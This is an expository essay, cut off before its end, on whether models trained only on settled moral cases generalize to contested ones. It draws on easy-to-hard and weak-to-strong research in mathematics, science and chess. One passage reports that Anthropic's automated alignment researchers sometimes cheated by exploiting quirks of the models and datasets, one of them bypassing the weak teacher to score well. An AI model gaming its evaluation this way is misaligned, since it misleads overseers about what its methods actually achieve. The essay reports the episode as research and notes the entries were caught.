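# Whether easy-to-hard generalization carries over from verifiable tasks to contested ethics

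## The question and the terms it needs

Easy-to-hard generalization occurs when a machine-learning model trained only on easy problems with correct labels performs well on hard ones. Researchers have studied it mostly in mathematics, science and code, where someone can check an answer. Whether anything similar happens in ethics is an open question. Developers can confidently label answers in some moral cases, such as whether cruelty for amusement is wrong, but informed and careful people still disagree about others. If training on the agreed cases gave a model good judgment on the disputed ones, people could usefully consult it where they most need advice. If it did not, the same training could produce a model that passes every moral test anyone knows how to grade but is unreliable on other moral questions.

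### Pretraining, finetuning and labels

Language models go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, a developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other material, and the model forms internal representations of the patterns in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the result as a base model with a broad stock of information. Finetuning then adjusts that model on a smaller, more specific body of material, which often consists of labeled examples. A label is the answer that someone has marked as correct, such as "B" for a multiple-choice question or "wrong" for the description of an act.

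Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives rewards for good ones. The reward may come from people's preferences. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable task is one whose answers someone can check against an answer key (a set of correct answers used for grading), a proof or a program test.

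A trainer uses a set of labels to teach the model a labeling rule, the function from cases to correct labels. The training data contains only a finite number of labeled cases, and from these the model has to learn a function that also gives correct labels for the rest.

### The supervision problem

All this depends on somebody producing correct labels, which gets harder as the problems do. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, point to physics problems that have objective answers but are so specialized that people with a PhD, or studying for one, can get as many as 40% of them wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from the AI developer OpenAI, imagine a more extreme case in which a model more capable than any human writes a million lines of very complicated code. No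 human could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Labels therefore become expensive, then noisy, then unavailable for the problems where a capable system would be most useful. Researchers call this the scalable oversight problem.

One response is for people to supervise a model only on easier tasks. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ask whether a model trained this way can still excel at harder ones. They used competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The training material included solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

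A related idea is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's imperfect labels outperforms that weaker model. The trainer there has labels for every problem, but some of them are wrong. In easy-to-hard generalization, the trainer has reliable labels for the easy problems and none for the hard ones. Either description could apply to moral training, since people also hold opinions on the disputed cases. But easy-to-hard generalization better fits the more cautious proposal, which is to train only on verdicts that almost nobody contests.

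There is some reason to think this could work. Burns and colleagues argue that a pretrained model may already represent much of what a task requires, so training need only draw it out, which is called elicitation. In verifiable domains, Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data usually improved performance on hard test questions by 70% to 100% as much as training on hard data did.

### From mathematics to ethics

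Moral cases seem to divide in the same way. A case is settled if almost all informed people agree on it, and contested if informed and careful people continue to disagree. A moral judge is a person or AI system whose verdicts on moral cases others might rely on. The hope is that developers could train a model on settled cases and then rely on it as a moral judge in contested ones.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, describes moral philosophy in roughly these terms. Carlsmith compares our intuitions and practices about familiar cases to training data. Extending a concept such as honesty to an unfamiliar case then resembles out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning, meaning performance on inputs unlike those in training. Philosophers do this by going back and forth between intuitions about cases and explicit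 principles, revising either when they clash.

Carlsmith does not conclude that ethics will turn out like mathematics. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to some cases, even though people care a good deal about how it is done. His example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Existing practice might extend to that case in several ways that give different verdicts. He adds that ethics never provides the empirical feedback that forecasts eventually receive. Even if people come to agree on an answer, it may not be the right one.

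The central doubt about the analogy is that a contested moral case may not be a harder version of a settled one in the way that a level 5 mathematics problem is a harder version of a level 1 problem. Both mathematics problems have an answer in the same sense, which may not be true of the two moral cases. Hase and colleagues count disagreement among people of similar expertise as one thing that can make a problem hard, provided that these people disagree "while agreeing that there is an objective solution." In ethics, one cannot assume that agreement. Many philosophers cite moral disagreement as evidence against moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* points out that others have used such disagreement to support realism.

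Measurement is also a problem, and would remain one even if every contested case had a correct answer. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers withheld the answers to the hard problems from the model and kept them for scoring, so they could tell whether the training had worked. Nobody has such answers for contested ethics. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) raises the same problem for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend: you cannot directly measure generalization to a task if you cannot evaluate performance on it.

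Researchers can get around this by changing what counts as success. *MoralReason* (2025) used 680 highly ambiguous moral scenarios and trained models to reason within a chosen ethical framework, such as utilitarianism (which judges acts by the welfare they produce) or deontology (which judges them by duties and constraints). The models got better at applying these two frameworks to scenarios outside their training data. This is real generalization, but the score measures fit with the chosen framework. Somebody still has to choose the framework, and that choice is a large part of what people disagree about.

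### A promise to help a friend

Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to break the promise just to see a film. Almost everyone also agrees that she should let the friend wait while she saves a drowning child, if only she can save the child. But careful people disagree about whether she should break the promise to drive a stranger to a job interview he would otherwise miss. Some think the promise gave her friend a claim on her time that the stranger lacks. Others think a job matters far more than an afternoon of carrying boxes.

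The British philosopher W. D. Ross discussed an earlier version of the example in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930). He considers a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and says that he would certainly think himself justified in breaking it to prevent a serious accident. The philosophers he is arguing against agree, but they explain the verdict by the greater good that breaking the promise brings about. Ross explains it by a conflict of duties in which the duty to relieve distress is, on this occasion, more pressing. Both sides would therefore give the case the same label for different reasons.

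Such differences could matter a great deal for a model. Suppose one labeling rule permits breaking a promise whenever this does more good overall, and another permits it only to prevent death or serious injury. Both forbid skipping the move for a film, at least if the friend's need for help outweighs the pleasure of an evening out, and both permit skipping it to save the child. They differ on driving the stranger to the job interview, which the first may well permit and the second forbids. A perfect score on the film and the drowning child would therefore be no evidence of which rule the model had learned.

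Comparisons of models with people already show something like this. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that models can closely match the majority of human labels while the moral grounds they express differ systematically from human ones. It warns that such models may generalize differently in new cases.

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a short announcement of the work by Burns and colleagues, asks whether a strong model will generalize according to its supervisor's "underlying intent." In mathematics that intent is clear enough, because whoever labels an easy problem wants the correct answer to that problem and to the hard ones. But someone who labels the film case and the drowning case may have no view about the interview, beyond wanting the right verdict if there is one.

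### Four reasons why a case may be contested

People might disagree about the job interview for at least four reasons, and the analogy with mathematics fares differently under each.

A correct verdict may follow from considerations that everyone accepts, but be hard to find because it takes more care than most people bring to the matter. They would have to work out how far the friend has relied on the promise, whether she would have released the woman from it if asked, and what promises would be worth if people broke them for reasons of this size. If so, the interview case is to the film case roughly what a level 5 problem is to a level 1 problem. The analogy is strongest here, and a model that reasons well could conceivably find the answer before people do.

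Or two values may conflict, with no general rule for how much of one makes up for a given loss of the other. Loyalty to a friend is a reason to keep the promise, and the stranger's welfare is a reason to break it. This is a problem for training because the settled cases are so lopsided that almost any way of weighing loyalty against welfare gives the accepted verdicts about the film and the drowning child. Those verdicts therefore do little to determine the weighing on which the interview depends, and adding many more cases like them would not obviously help.

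The question may also have no determinate answer. Philosophers call a question indeterminate when no fact makes one answer correct. For example, there may be no fact about exactly how many grains of sand make a heap. If the question is indeterminate, a confident "right" or "wrong" from the model would be a mistake, and the best response would be that neither is correct. But a training set made up entirely of settled cases contains no example of that response, because every case in it has an accepted verdict.

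Lastly, people may disagree about non-moral facts, or some of them may be biased. Two people who weigh friends and strangers identically can still reach opposite verdicts if one believes that three other helpers are coming on Saturday and the other believes that nobody is. The analogy holds fairly well for factual disagreements, since a model could apply the rule it learned from settled cases to better information, and someone could check part of its work. Bias is harder to handle. If it affects only the contested cases, as when the friend with a van full of boxes judges whether others should help, then training on settled ones might avoid it. But a bias that nearly everyone shares produces agreement, so the settled cases will include biased verdicts labeled as correct. Carlsmith observes that good philosophy sometimes overturns existing practice and does not merely extend it, as when someone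 who thought that eating meat was fine decides that it is wrong. A model that faithfully extended the old labels would miss such changes.

Several of these reasons can apply to one case, and people disagree about which of them do. The cases that divide current AI models seem to be disputed for different reasons. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models on moral scenarios and sorted the scenarios by whether the models agreed when answering without extended reasoning. The models agreed on 79 scenarios. The disputed ones included torture in a ticking-bomb case, predictive policing, and variants of the footbridge case, in which pushing one person off a bridge would save several others from a runaway trolley. Much of the dispute over predictive policing is plausibly about facts, such as whether it reduces crime and how often it singles out the wrong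 people. The facts of the footbridge case are stipulated, so the disagreement must have another source. Training on settled cases may therefore help with predictive policing but do little for the footbridge case.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether training on settled moral cases extends to contested ones is a separate question from whether training on mathematics and code improves moral judgment. People probably confuse the two because both involve moving from problems that people can grade to problems they cannot. To test the first, one could train a model on verdicts about films and drowning children and then ask it about the job interview. To test the second, one could train it on thousands of proofs and programs, none of which involve promises, and then ask it about the interview.

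Either kind of training might work while the other failed. A model might learn good moral judgment from moral examples and gain nothing from proofs, or practice in careful reasoning might help it with moral problems even if the settled cases did not determine the contested verdicts. The evidence for the two also differs. Hase and colleagues tested models on harder questions from the same datasets that supplied the easy ones. By analogy, their results support the hope that settled moral cases will extend to contested ones, but they give almost no reason to expect that skill in mathematics will spread to ethics.

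Some people expect that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of largely verifiable tasks will eventually improve performance on tasks without clear evaluation criteria. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, who call such tasks fuzzy, are skeptical. Models already write well, and writing is fuzzy, but people can usually recognize good writing. Human feedback, or a model's criticism of its own drafts, therefore explains the success better than spillover from mathematics does. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so that a human grader's approval no longer indicates a correct answer.

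Their subject is automating alignment research, and it is not obvious that contested moral cases belong in the same category. Calling human judgment about the job interview systematically flawed assumes that there is a correct verdict. That assumption holds if the answer is merely hard to find or if the trouble is bias, but it fails if the case is indeterminate.

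## What experiments on mathematics, science and chess found

Studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly found strong transfer from easy problems to hard ones, although difficult chess puzzles were an exception. Later work that measured difficulty more finely found much less transfer. The models in the early studies are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The researchers' choices about what to compare still matter, because the same choices would affect any test in ethics.

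### From school science to college exams

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions. ARC consists of grade 3 to 8 science questions from American schools. They took high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8k contains grade-school mathematics word problems. Most of their results come from Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, but they also tried smaller Llama models and two models from other developers.

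The researchers measured the difficulty of questions in seven ways. Six reflect human ideas of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on how poorly smaller models did on the question. These measures agreed surprisingly little, so the researchers tested transfer separately for each.

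The training was light. In the main experiments, the model simply saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. In others, the researchers used 160 examples to adjust the model itself or to fit a simple classifier to its internal representations. They then compared three accuracy scores, all on hard test questions: one after training on easy examples (Easy), one after training on hard examples (Hard), and one with no examples at all (Unsupervised). From these they calculated the supervision gap recovered:

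supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones. The hard examples raised its score by 10 points and the easy ones by 8, so the easy examples recovered 80% of the gap. The researchers' range of 70% to 100% is for this ratio, and it held for every human measure in their main results with Llama-2-70b.

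A high percentage can still reflect a small improvement, however. Across all the MMLU questions in the study, easy and hard, ten examples raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%. When the gap is that small, a little noise in any of the scores changes the ratio a lot. The estimate for transfer from high-school to college questions was 0.97 ± 0.59 (95% confidence interval). For StrategyQA it was 0.72 ± 0.93, a range that includes zero. The estimate for school science is much more precise, at 0.96 ± 0.10 when grade level defines difficulty.

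Hase and colleagues gave the model trivially simple questions in the same multiple-choice format to check whether the easy examples had only shown it how to answer such questions. Accuracy on the hard test still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format cannot be the whole explanation. They could not rule out that some test questions had appeared in the models' pretraining data, so the models might have remembered answers rather than worked them out.

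They also found that easy data has a practical advantage because people label it more accurately. In a simulation with MMLU questions, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. This is encouraging for the plan to train only on settled moral cases, since people would probably mislabel contested ones more often, if those cases have correct labels at all. But the researchers warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

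### Weak supervisors and hard chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and they treated its score as the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

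performance gap recovered = (Student − Weak supervisor) / (Ceiling − Weak supervisor)

To take another invented example, if the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The researchers tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, a few of them about ethics. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. With the smallest supervisors, the median recovery was only about a quarter, unless the researchers also trained the student to rely on its own confident answers. Results were worse when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

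An appendix to the same paper reports on easy-to-hard generalization itself. The cleanest test used chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates them with the Elo system from competitive chess. Lichess treats every attempt at a puzzle as a game between the player and the puzzle, so a puzzle's rating rises when people fail to solve it. The researchers usually trained models on 50,000 puzzles rated below some cutoff between 800 and 1300, then tested whether the models could find the first move of other puzzles.

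Training on thousands of easy chess puzzles with perfect labels raised the models' average accuracy. They often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, so the gains extended beyond the difficulty range of their training. But on puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as the same models without this training, or slightly worse. That baseline was strong because pretraining had included games by players rated 1800 or higher.

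Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1200 would have even odds of solving a puzzle rated 1200 and about a 1% chance of solving one rated 2000. The puzzle ratings are an imperfect guide to how hard the models' task was, because they apply to the whole sequence of moves and the models only had to find the first.

On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could consistently label it correctly. They held the number of training examples fixed, used only correct labels, and varied the maximum difficulty. Including harder examples generally improved accuracy, although large models often did well after training on easy ones. They concluded that easy-to-hard generalization is a real problem even when every label is correct.

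### Training an evaluator on easy problems

Sun and colleagues trained an evaluator, a model that scores proposed solutions, on their easier competition problems (levels 1 to 3). Such an evaluator can then supervise another model's attempts at levels 4 and 5. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as showing that models trained to solve easy problems did not necessarily do well on harder ones, but evaluators trained on easy problems could.

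An evaluator might generalize to harder problems better than a solver for two reasons. First, checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 times 97 is correct. Second, hard mathematics problems tend to have longer solutions of fairly ordinary steps. A solver has to choose the right step every time, while an evaluator only has to recognize whether each step follows from the previous ones. An evaluator that learned to do this on level 2 problems may also be able to do it on level 5 problems.

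A solver that rarely succeeds can still be useful if an evaluator reliably picks out its correct attempts. Suppose the solver gets a hard problem right on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 is correct is 1 − 0.95^50, so the evaluator would raise the success rate on that problem from 5% to about 92%. The evaluator's scores could also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning to improve the solver.

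Contested moral cases may not offer the same advantage. In the job interview case, anyone can produce the two candidate answers, "break the promise" and "keep it," so all of the difficulty is in evaluating them. An evaluator might be able to check the steps of a moral argument, but people who disagree about the verdict often also disagree about whether a step is acceptable.

### Ten levels of difficulty

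Kordi and colleagues suspected that human ideas of difficulty had made the earlier findings unclear, so they measured the difficulty of questions by how well language models answered them. For each of six datasets, including ARC, GSM8k and a harder version of MMLU, they collected the published answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models. They then applied item response theory, a set of statistical methods that testing companies use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students at the same time.

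They used the simplest version, the Rasch model. It gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and it assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to about 88% when ability is 2 units higher and falls to about 12% when ability is 2 units lower. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers. Elo ratings use the same kind of equation, except that on Lichess people attempt the puzzles.

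The researchers ranked the questions in each dataset by difficulty and divided them into ten equal bins. They trained a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine, repeating this for every bin and for seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Gains were largest in neighboring bins and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On the harder version of MMLU, for example, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but much worse on the harder half of the questions. Training on a distant bin sometimes lowered a model's score below what it was before training. Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was also limited.

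The pattern varied by model and benchmark. On GSM8k, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer across difficulty levels, while the Llama models showed almost none for most difficulty bins. On ARC, training on any one bin barely changed accuracy on the others.

Some of the weak transfer may be due to too little training data. Each bin holds a tenth of a dataset, which is only about 117 questions for ARC and 76 for MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles in story form. The researchers left two other datasets out of their main results because training on bins of fewer than 55 questions had no noticeable effect on the models. But the harder version of MMLU has about 1,200 questions per bin, and transfer still weakened as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew.

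Kordi and colleagues cite other studies with different results. Pikus and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on only the hardest examples beat training on all of them, and Ding and colleagues found that models did best on questions of the same difficulty as their training data. A developer who read only one of these papers could conclude that easy data is nearly sufficient or nearly useless.

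### Changes of form, and automated research

A problem can differ from the training examples without being harder. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, studied planning problems in which some steps can run in parallel. If heating the oven takes 15 minutes, mixing the dough takes 10 and baking takes 30, the shortest possible time is 45 minutes, because the dough can be mixed while the oven heats. The researchers wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph and as computer code, and the same procedure solves all three versions.

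Models that learned the procedure in one form mostly failed to apply it in another. After training on graphs alone, a small Qwen model did not recognize the same structure in a problem written in ordinary language and added up all the durations. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues compared this with transfer across difficulty by training models only on the smaller planning problems and testing them on larger ones in the same form. Three of the four training methods, all but finetuning on final answers with no reasoning shown, improved performance on the larger problems. Transfer between forms, by contrast, was close to zero or negative.

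This is a warning for ethics, where contested cases can differ from settled ones in more than difficulty. A story about breaking a promise to see a film changes little if the promise is broken to drive a stranger to an interview. But many settled cases about consent involve two people and a borrowed object, while many contested ones involve laws on organ donation or the use of medical data. A model might handle consent well in the stories but fail to identify the same issue in the laws. Lin and colleagues found a partial remedy. Training on graphs and then on ordinary language worked better than training on ordinary language alone for the same number of steps. However, this still required correct answers in ordinary language, which contested ethics lacks.

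AI systems have also helped improve weak-to-strong generalization. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with a small Qwen model as the weak teacher and a larger one as the student. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five more days, raised this to 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, which they had not worked on while developing it.

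However, the same method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using its own training systems. Anthropic thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial, but it also says the automated researchers tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they had. Some cheated, including one that found the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

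The automated researchers could also submit every idea to a server that returned its score. Anthropic chose the problem partly because it has a single objective measure of success. Contested moral cases have no such measure, so one could only develop a method on mathematics or chat and hope it worked for ethics. The method's failure on Claude Sonnet 4 is a reason for caution, because it did not carry over even to a larger model.

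### Why the findings conflict

Part of the conflict comes from differences in how difficulty is measured. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty were only weakly related to their own ranking on most datasets. Their hardest bin included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Large Llama and Qwen models got it wrong, while a college-level question about classifying an enzyme fell into the easiest bin. If a set of "easy" questions includes many that are hard for models, training on it in effect covers a wide range of difficulty, so good results on the "hard" set are less surprising.

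Human measures of difficulty are still reasonable to use. Hase and colleagues argue that they provide the more realistic test, because people can only provide reliable labels for questions they find manageable. Ethics is similar, because a developer would choose training cases that people agree on. Those cases may or may not be easy for a model. If they are easy, the narrow transfer that Kordi and colleagues found is the better guide. But if some settled cases are quite hard for models, the training data is more varied in difficulty than it looks, and there is more reason to hope for transfer to contested cases.

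The studies also use different baselines, so the same result can count as a success by one measure and a failure by another. In a hypothetical case, a weak supervisor scores 60%, a strong model scores 80% before any training and 78% after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is 85%. The performance gap recovered, measured from the supervisor's score, is 18/25, or 72%, even though training made the model worse. If the baseline is instead the untrained model's score, as Hase and colleagues recommend, the result is −2/5, or −40%. Burns and colleagues report a similar decline in chess, where some strong models with very weak supervisors ended up below their own untrained scores.

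Kordi and colleagues also use the untrained score as their baseline, but they report the change in accuracy without dividing it by the gain from hard training. They could not have made quite the same calculation as Hase and colleagues, because they never tested a model on the bin it was trained on. Their models had also already been trained to follow instructions, whereas the main model in the earlier study had only been pretrained. A few easy examples may improve accuracy much more when a model has not already learned to answer questions.

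The size of the difficulty gap also matters, and the studies agree on this more than their titles suggest. In all of these experiments, easy training helped most with problems that were only moderately harder. When Hase and colleagues replaced high-school examples with ARC questions from lower grades, transfer to college questions weakened. Training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap, and training on third-grade ones recovered 57%. The chess models improved somewhat beyond their training range and then stopped improving. Kordi and colleagues found the largest gains in neighboring difficulty bins.

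Moral cases have no Elo ratings, so the width of the corresponding gap is hard to judge. The step from the film to the job interview could be like the step from high school to college, or like that from an 800-rated puzzle to a 2000-rated one. A developer might reduce the risk by including the hardest cases on which people still agree, such as breaking a promise to a friend to take a stranger with a broken arm to the hospital. Shortening the distance this way usually helps, at least in verifiable domains.

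## Why easy labels can be enough, and what that requires

Ten solved high-school questions contain too little physics or chemistry to teach a model to answer college questions. If they help anyway, the model probably learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the examples mainly directed it to that knowledge. This elicitation account is the usual explanation of easy-to-hard generalization. It suggests that easy labels are enough only when the model already has the relevant concept and that concept also gives the right answers in hard cases.

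### From pretraining to hard questions

A model has to pick up on many features of text to predict it well. Given the sentence "The Nile is in Africa," it may represent the topic, the tone, whether the sentence is true and whether most people would believe it. A developer who wants the model to sort true statements from false ones has to get it to use truth and ignore the other features.

Easy labels rule out some of the features a model might learn to track instead of truth. Suppose the developer labels "Seven is larger than four" as true and "Two is larger than nine" as false. Both sentences have the same topic and tone, so the labels must depend on something else. Truth fits the labels, so training strengthens the connection between truth and the model's answer. The model formed its concept of truth from textbooks and research papers as well as simple sentences, so it may apply that concept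 to a claim about enzymes even though no label mentioned enzymes. But the model could also learn to track whether most people would believe a sentence, because that fits both labels too.

Hase and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, in which a few easy examples may lead a model to answer from an internal representation of truthfulness that works across subjects and levels of difficulty. Older studies of compositional generalization, which means solving new problems by combining parts learned separately, often found that neural networks did badly. Hase and colleagues think their results were better because Llama-2-70b had learned much more in pretraining.

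Some of the best evidence for elicitation comes from models that received no labels from people at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label datasets themselves. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others:

mutual predictability = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples)

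Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its proposed label and P is the probability the model gives that label. A set of labels scores well if they all follow one concept the model already has. Giving every example the same label would also score well, so the algorithm penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one mathematics problem as correct. Finetuning on the resulting labels worked about as well as finetuning on correct ones for checking solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and for recognizing common misconceptions. If a model can do this well without outside labels, it may have little left to learn from easy ones.

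### Salience and the learner's prior

The same researchers designed a task on which their method should fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned "sun," and they counted that poem as the better one. They asked the model which poem was better, and their algorithm did no better than chance. The model presumably had a concept of the sun, but it did not associate it with good poetry.

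It lacked salience, which is how readily a pretrained model settles on one concept over others that fit the same labels. There is no precise measure of salience yet, and Burns and colleagues list a good definition as an open problem. One rough test is whether a linear classifier can predict the right answers from the model's internal activations. In their experiments, such classifiers averaged 72% accuracy, while finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When the researchers first finetuned the model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels, a linear classifier trained on correct ones reached 78%, so even flawed training had made the right concept easier to find.

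EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with openly available models, offers a Bayesian reading of salience. In Bayesian reasoning, one starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data. The hypotheses here are labeling rules:

P(correct rule | labels) / P(rival rule | labels) = [P(labels | correct rule) / P(labels | rival rule)] × [P(correct rule) / P(rival rule)]

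A weak supervisor's labels include its mistakes, so they fit the rule "answer as the supervisor would" better than they fit the correct rule. The student can still learn the correct rule if its prior favors that rule strongly enough. Suppose the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 in favor of the correct rule, and the student is trained on 20 labels, of which 2 are wrong. The supervisor's rule gives these labels a probability of 1. The correct rule, with a 10% chance of error on each label, gives them a probability of 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015. The odds still favor the correct rule by about 15 to 1. But after 40 labels with 4 mistakes, they favor the supervisor's rule by about 44 to 1. Something like this may explain why Burns and colleagues often saw the accuracy of strong students rise early in training and then fall.

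The calculation changes when all the labels are correct, as in easy-to-hard generalization. If the correct rule and a rival both fit every label perfectly, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the labels don't change the odds between them. More easy labels would make no difference if both rules fit those too. The rule the model learns would then depend entirely on its prior, which in this account means on salience.

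### Changing the inputs or changing the rule

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two ways in which new cases can differ from training data. Let x be an input and y its label, and let P_easy and P_hard be the probabilities among easy and hard cases. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the labeling rule stays the same:

P_easy(x) ≠ P_hard(x), while P_easy(y | x) = P_hard(y | x)

In concept shift, the rule itself differs:

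P_easy(y | x) ≠ P_hard(y | x)

Training a model on two-digit sums and testing it on ten-digit ones is an example of covariate shift. Testing it instead on sums of hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2, is an example of concept shift. Burns and colleagues call easy-to-hard generalization "a classic covariate shift problem." They contrast it with their main experiments, which involve noisy labels and something closer to concept shift, because the model is trained on the supervisor's judgments but tested against the correct answers.

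Easy-to-hard generalization has to assume that the rule stays the same, because labels that follow one rule give no information about an unrelated one. But the equation for covariate shift is easier to satisfy than it seems. If no case is both easy and hard, we can always define a single rule that covers both, such as "use ordinary addition for easy problems and clock addition for hard ones." No sensible learner would arrive at that rule from the easy problems. Likewise, we could list the correct verdict on every moral case, settled or contested, and call the list one rule. Generalization therefore depends on whether the verdicts on contested cases continue a pattern that a learner could find in the settled ones.

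### A guarantee from neighboring cases

Under some conditions, we can prove that a model will do well on cases it had no labels for. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume a ground-truth function that gives every case a correct label. A teacher labels some of the cases, perhaps with mistakes, and leaves the rest unlabeled. To apply this to easy-to-hard generalization, we can treat the labeled cases as the easy ones and the unlabeled cases as the hard ones.

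Each case has a set of neighbors, which might be paraphrases of it or cases that the model represents similarly. In the simplest version of the theory, a model is robust at a case if it gives that case and all its neighbors the same label. The expansion condition requires that any sizable group of hard cases have neighbors among a large enough share of the easy ones. More precisely, for two numbers c and q, it requires that every relevant group U that contains more than a fraction q of the hard cases satisfy

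P(neighbors of U | easy) > c × P(U | hard)

If c is 0.5, for example, a group that makes up 10% of the hard cases must have neighbors that make up more than 5% of the easy cases. The condition applies separately to each correct label, so hard cases whose answer is "true" need easy neighbors whose answer is also "true." It only has to hold for groups that this type of model could get wrong, and for some related groups if the teacher makes mistakes.

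If a robust model gets a group of hard cases wrong, it must also get their easy neighbors wrong. But the model has learned to match the easy labels, so it cannot be wrong about many of those neighbors. When all the easy labels are correct, this argument gives a simple bound:

error on hard cases ≤ share of hard cases where the model is not robust + max(q, error on easy cases / c)

Suppose a model gets 2% of easy cases wrong and is not robust on 5% of hard ones, with c = 0.5 and q = 0.01. Its error on hard cases is then at most 5% + 4% = 9%. If c is only 0.1, the bound rises to 25%.

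Lang and colleagues tested the theory on movie reviews with a crude teacher. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible," negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. They then trained a simple classifier on a pretrained language model's representations of the reviews. On the reviews the teacher left unlabeled, the classifier's worst error rates in five training runs were 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This result depends on the representations. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only weighs individual words could match the teacher perfectly by using "incredible" and "horrible" alone, and would then learn nothing about the other reviews.

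The neighbors of a contested moral case are hard to identify. A paraphrase of the story about the promise and the job interview is just as contested as the original. We could instead count stories with slightly different stakes as neighbors, which would eventually connect the interview to both the film and the drowning child. But the film and the drowning child have opposite verdicts, so a correct model has to change its answer somewhere between them and cannot be robust there. If the answer changes among the contested cases, the bound is weakest for the cases we want to apply it to.

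### Four conditions

Together, these accounts suggest four conditions for relying on easy-to-hard generalization:

1. One labeling rule covers both the easy and the hard cases.
2. The model represents that rule, and the rule is salient to it.
3. The easy labels separate that rule from its rivals.
4. Someone can check a sample of the hard answers.

A very salient rule can partly make up for labels that fit several rules, and very informative labels can do the same for a rule that isn't very salient. Checking the model's answers is different, because a model might generalize perfectly without it, but nobody would have good grounds to rely on that model.

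### One rule for easy and hard cases

Adding column by column and carrying works for numbers of any length. Ten-digit sums take longer and are easier to get wrong, but they do not require a new understanding of addition.

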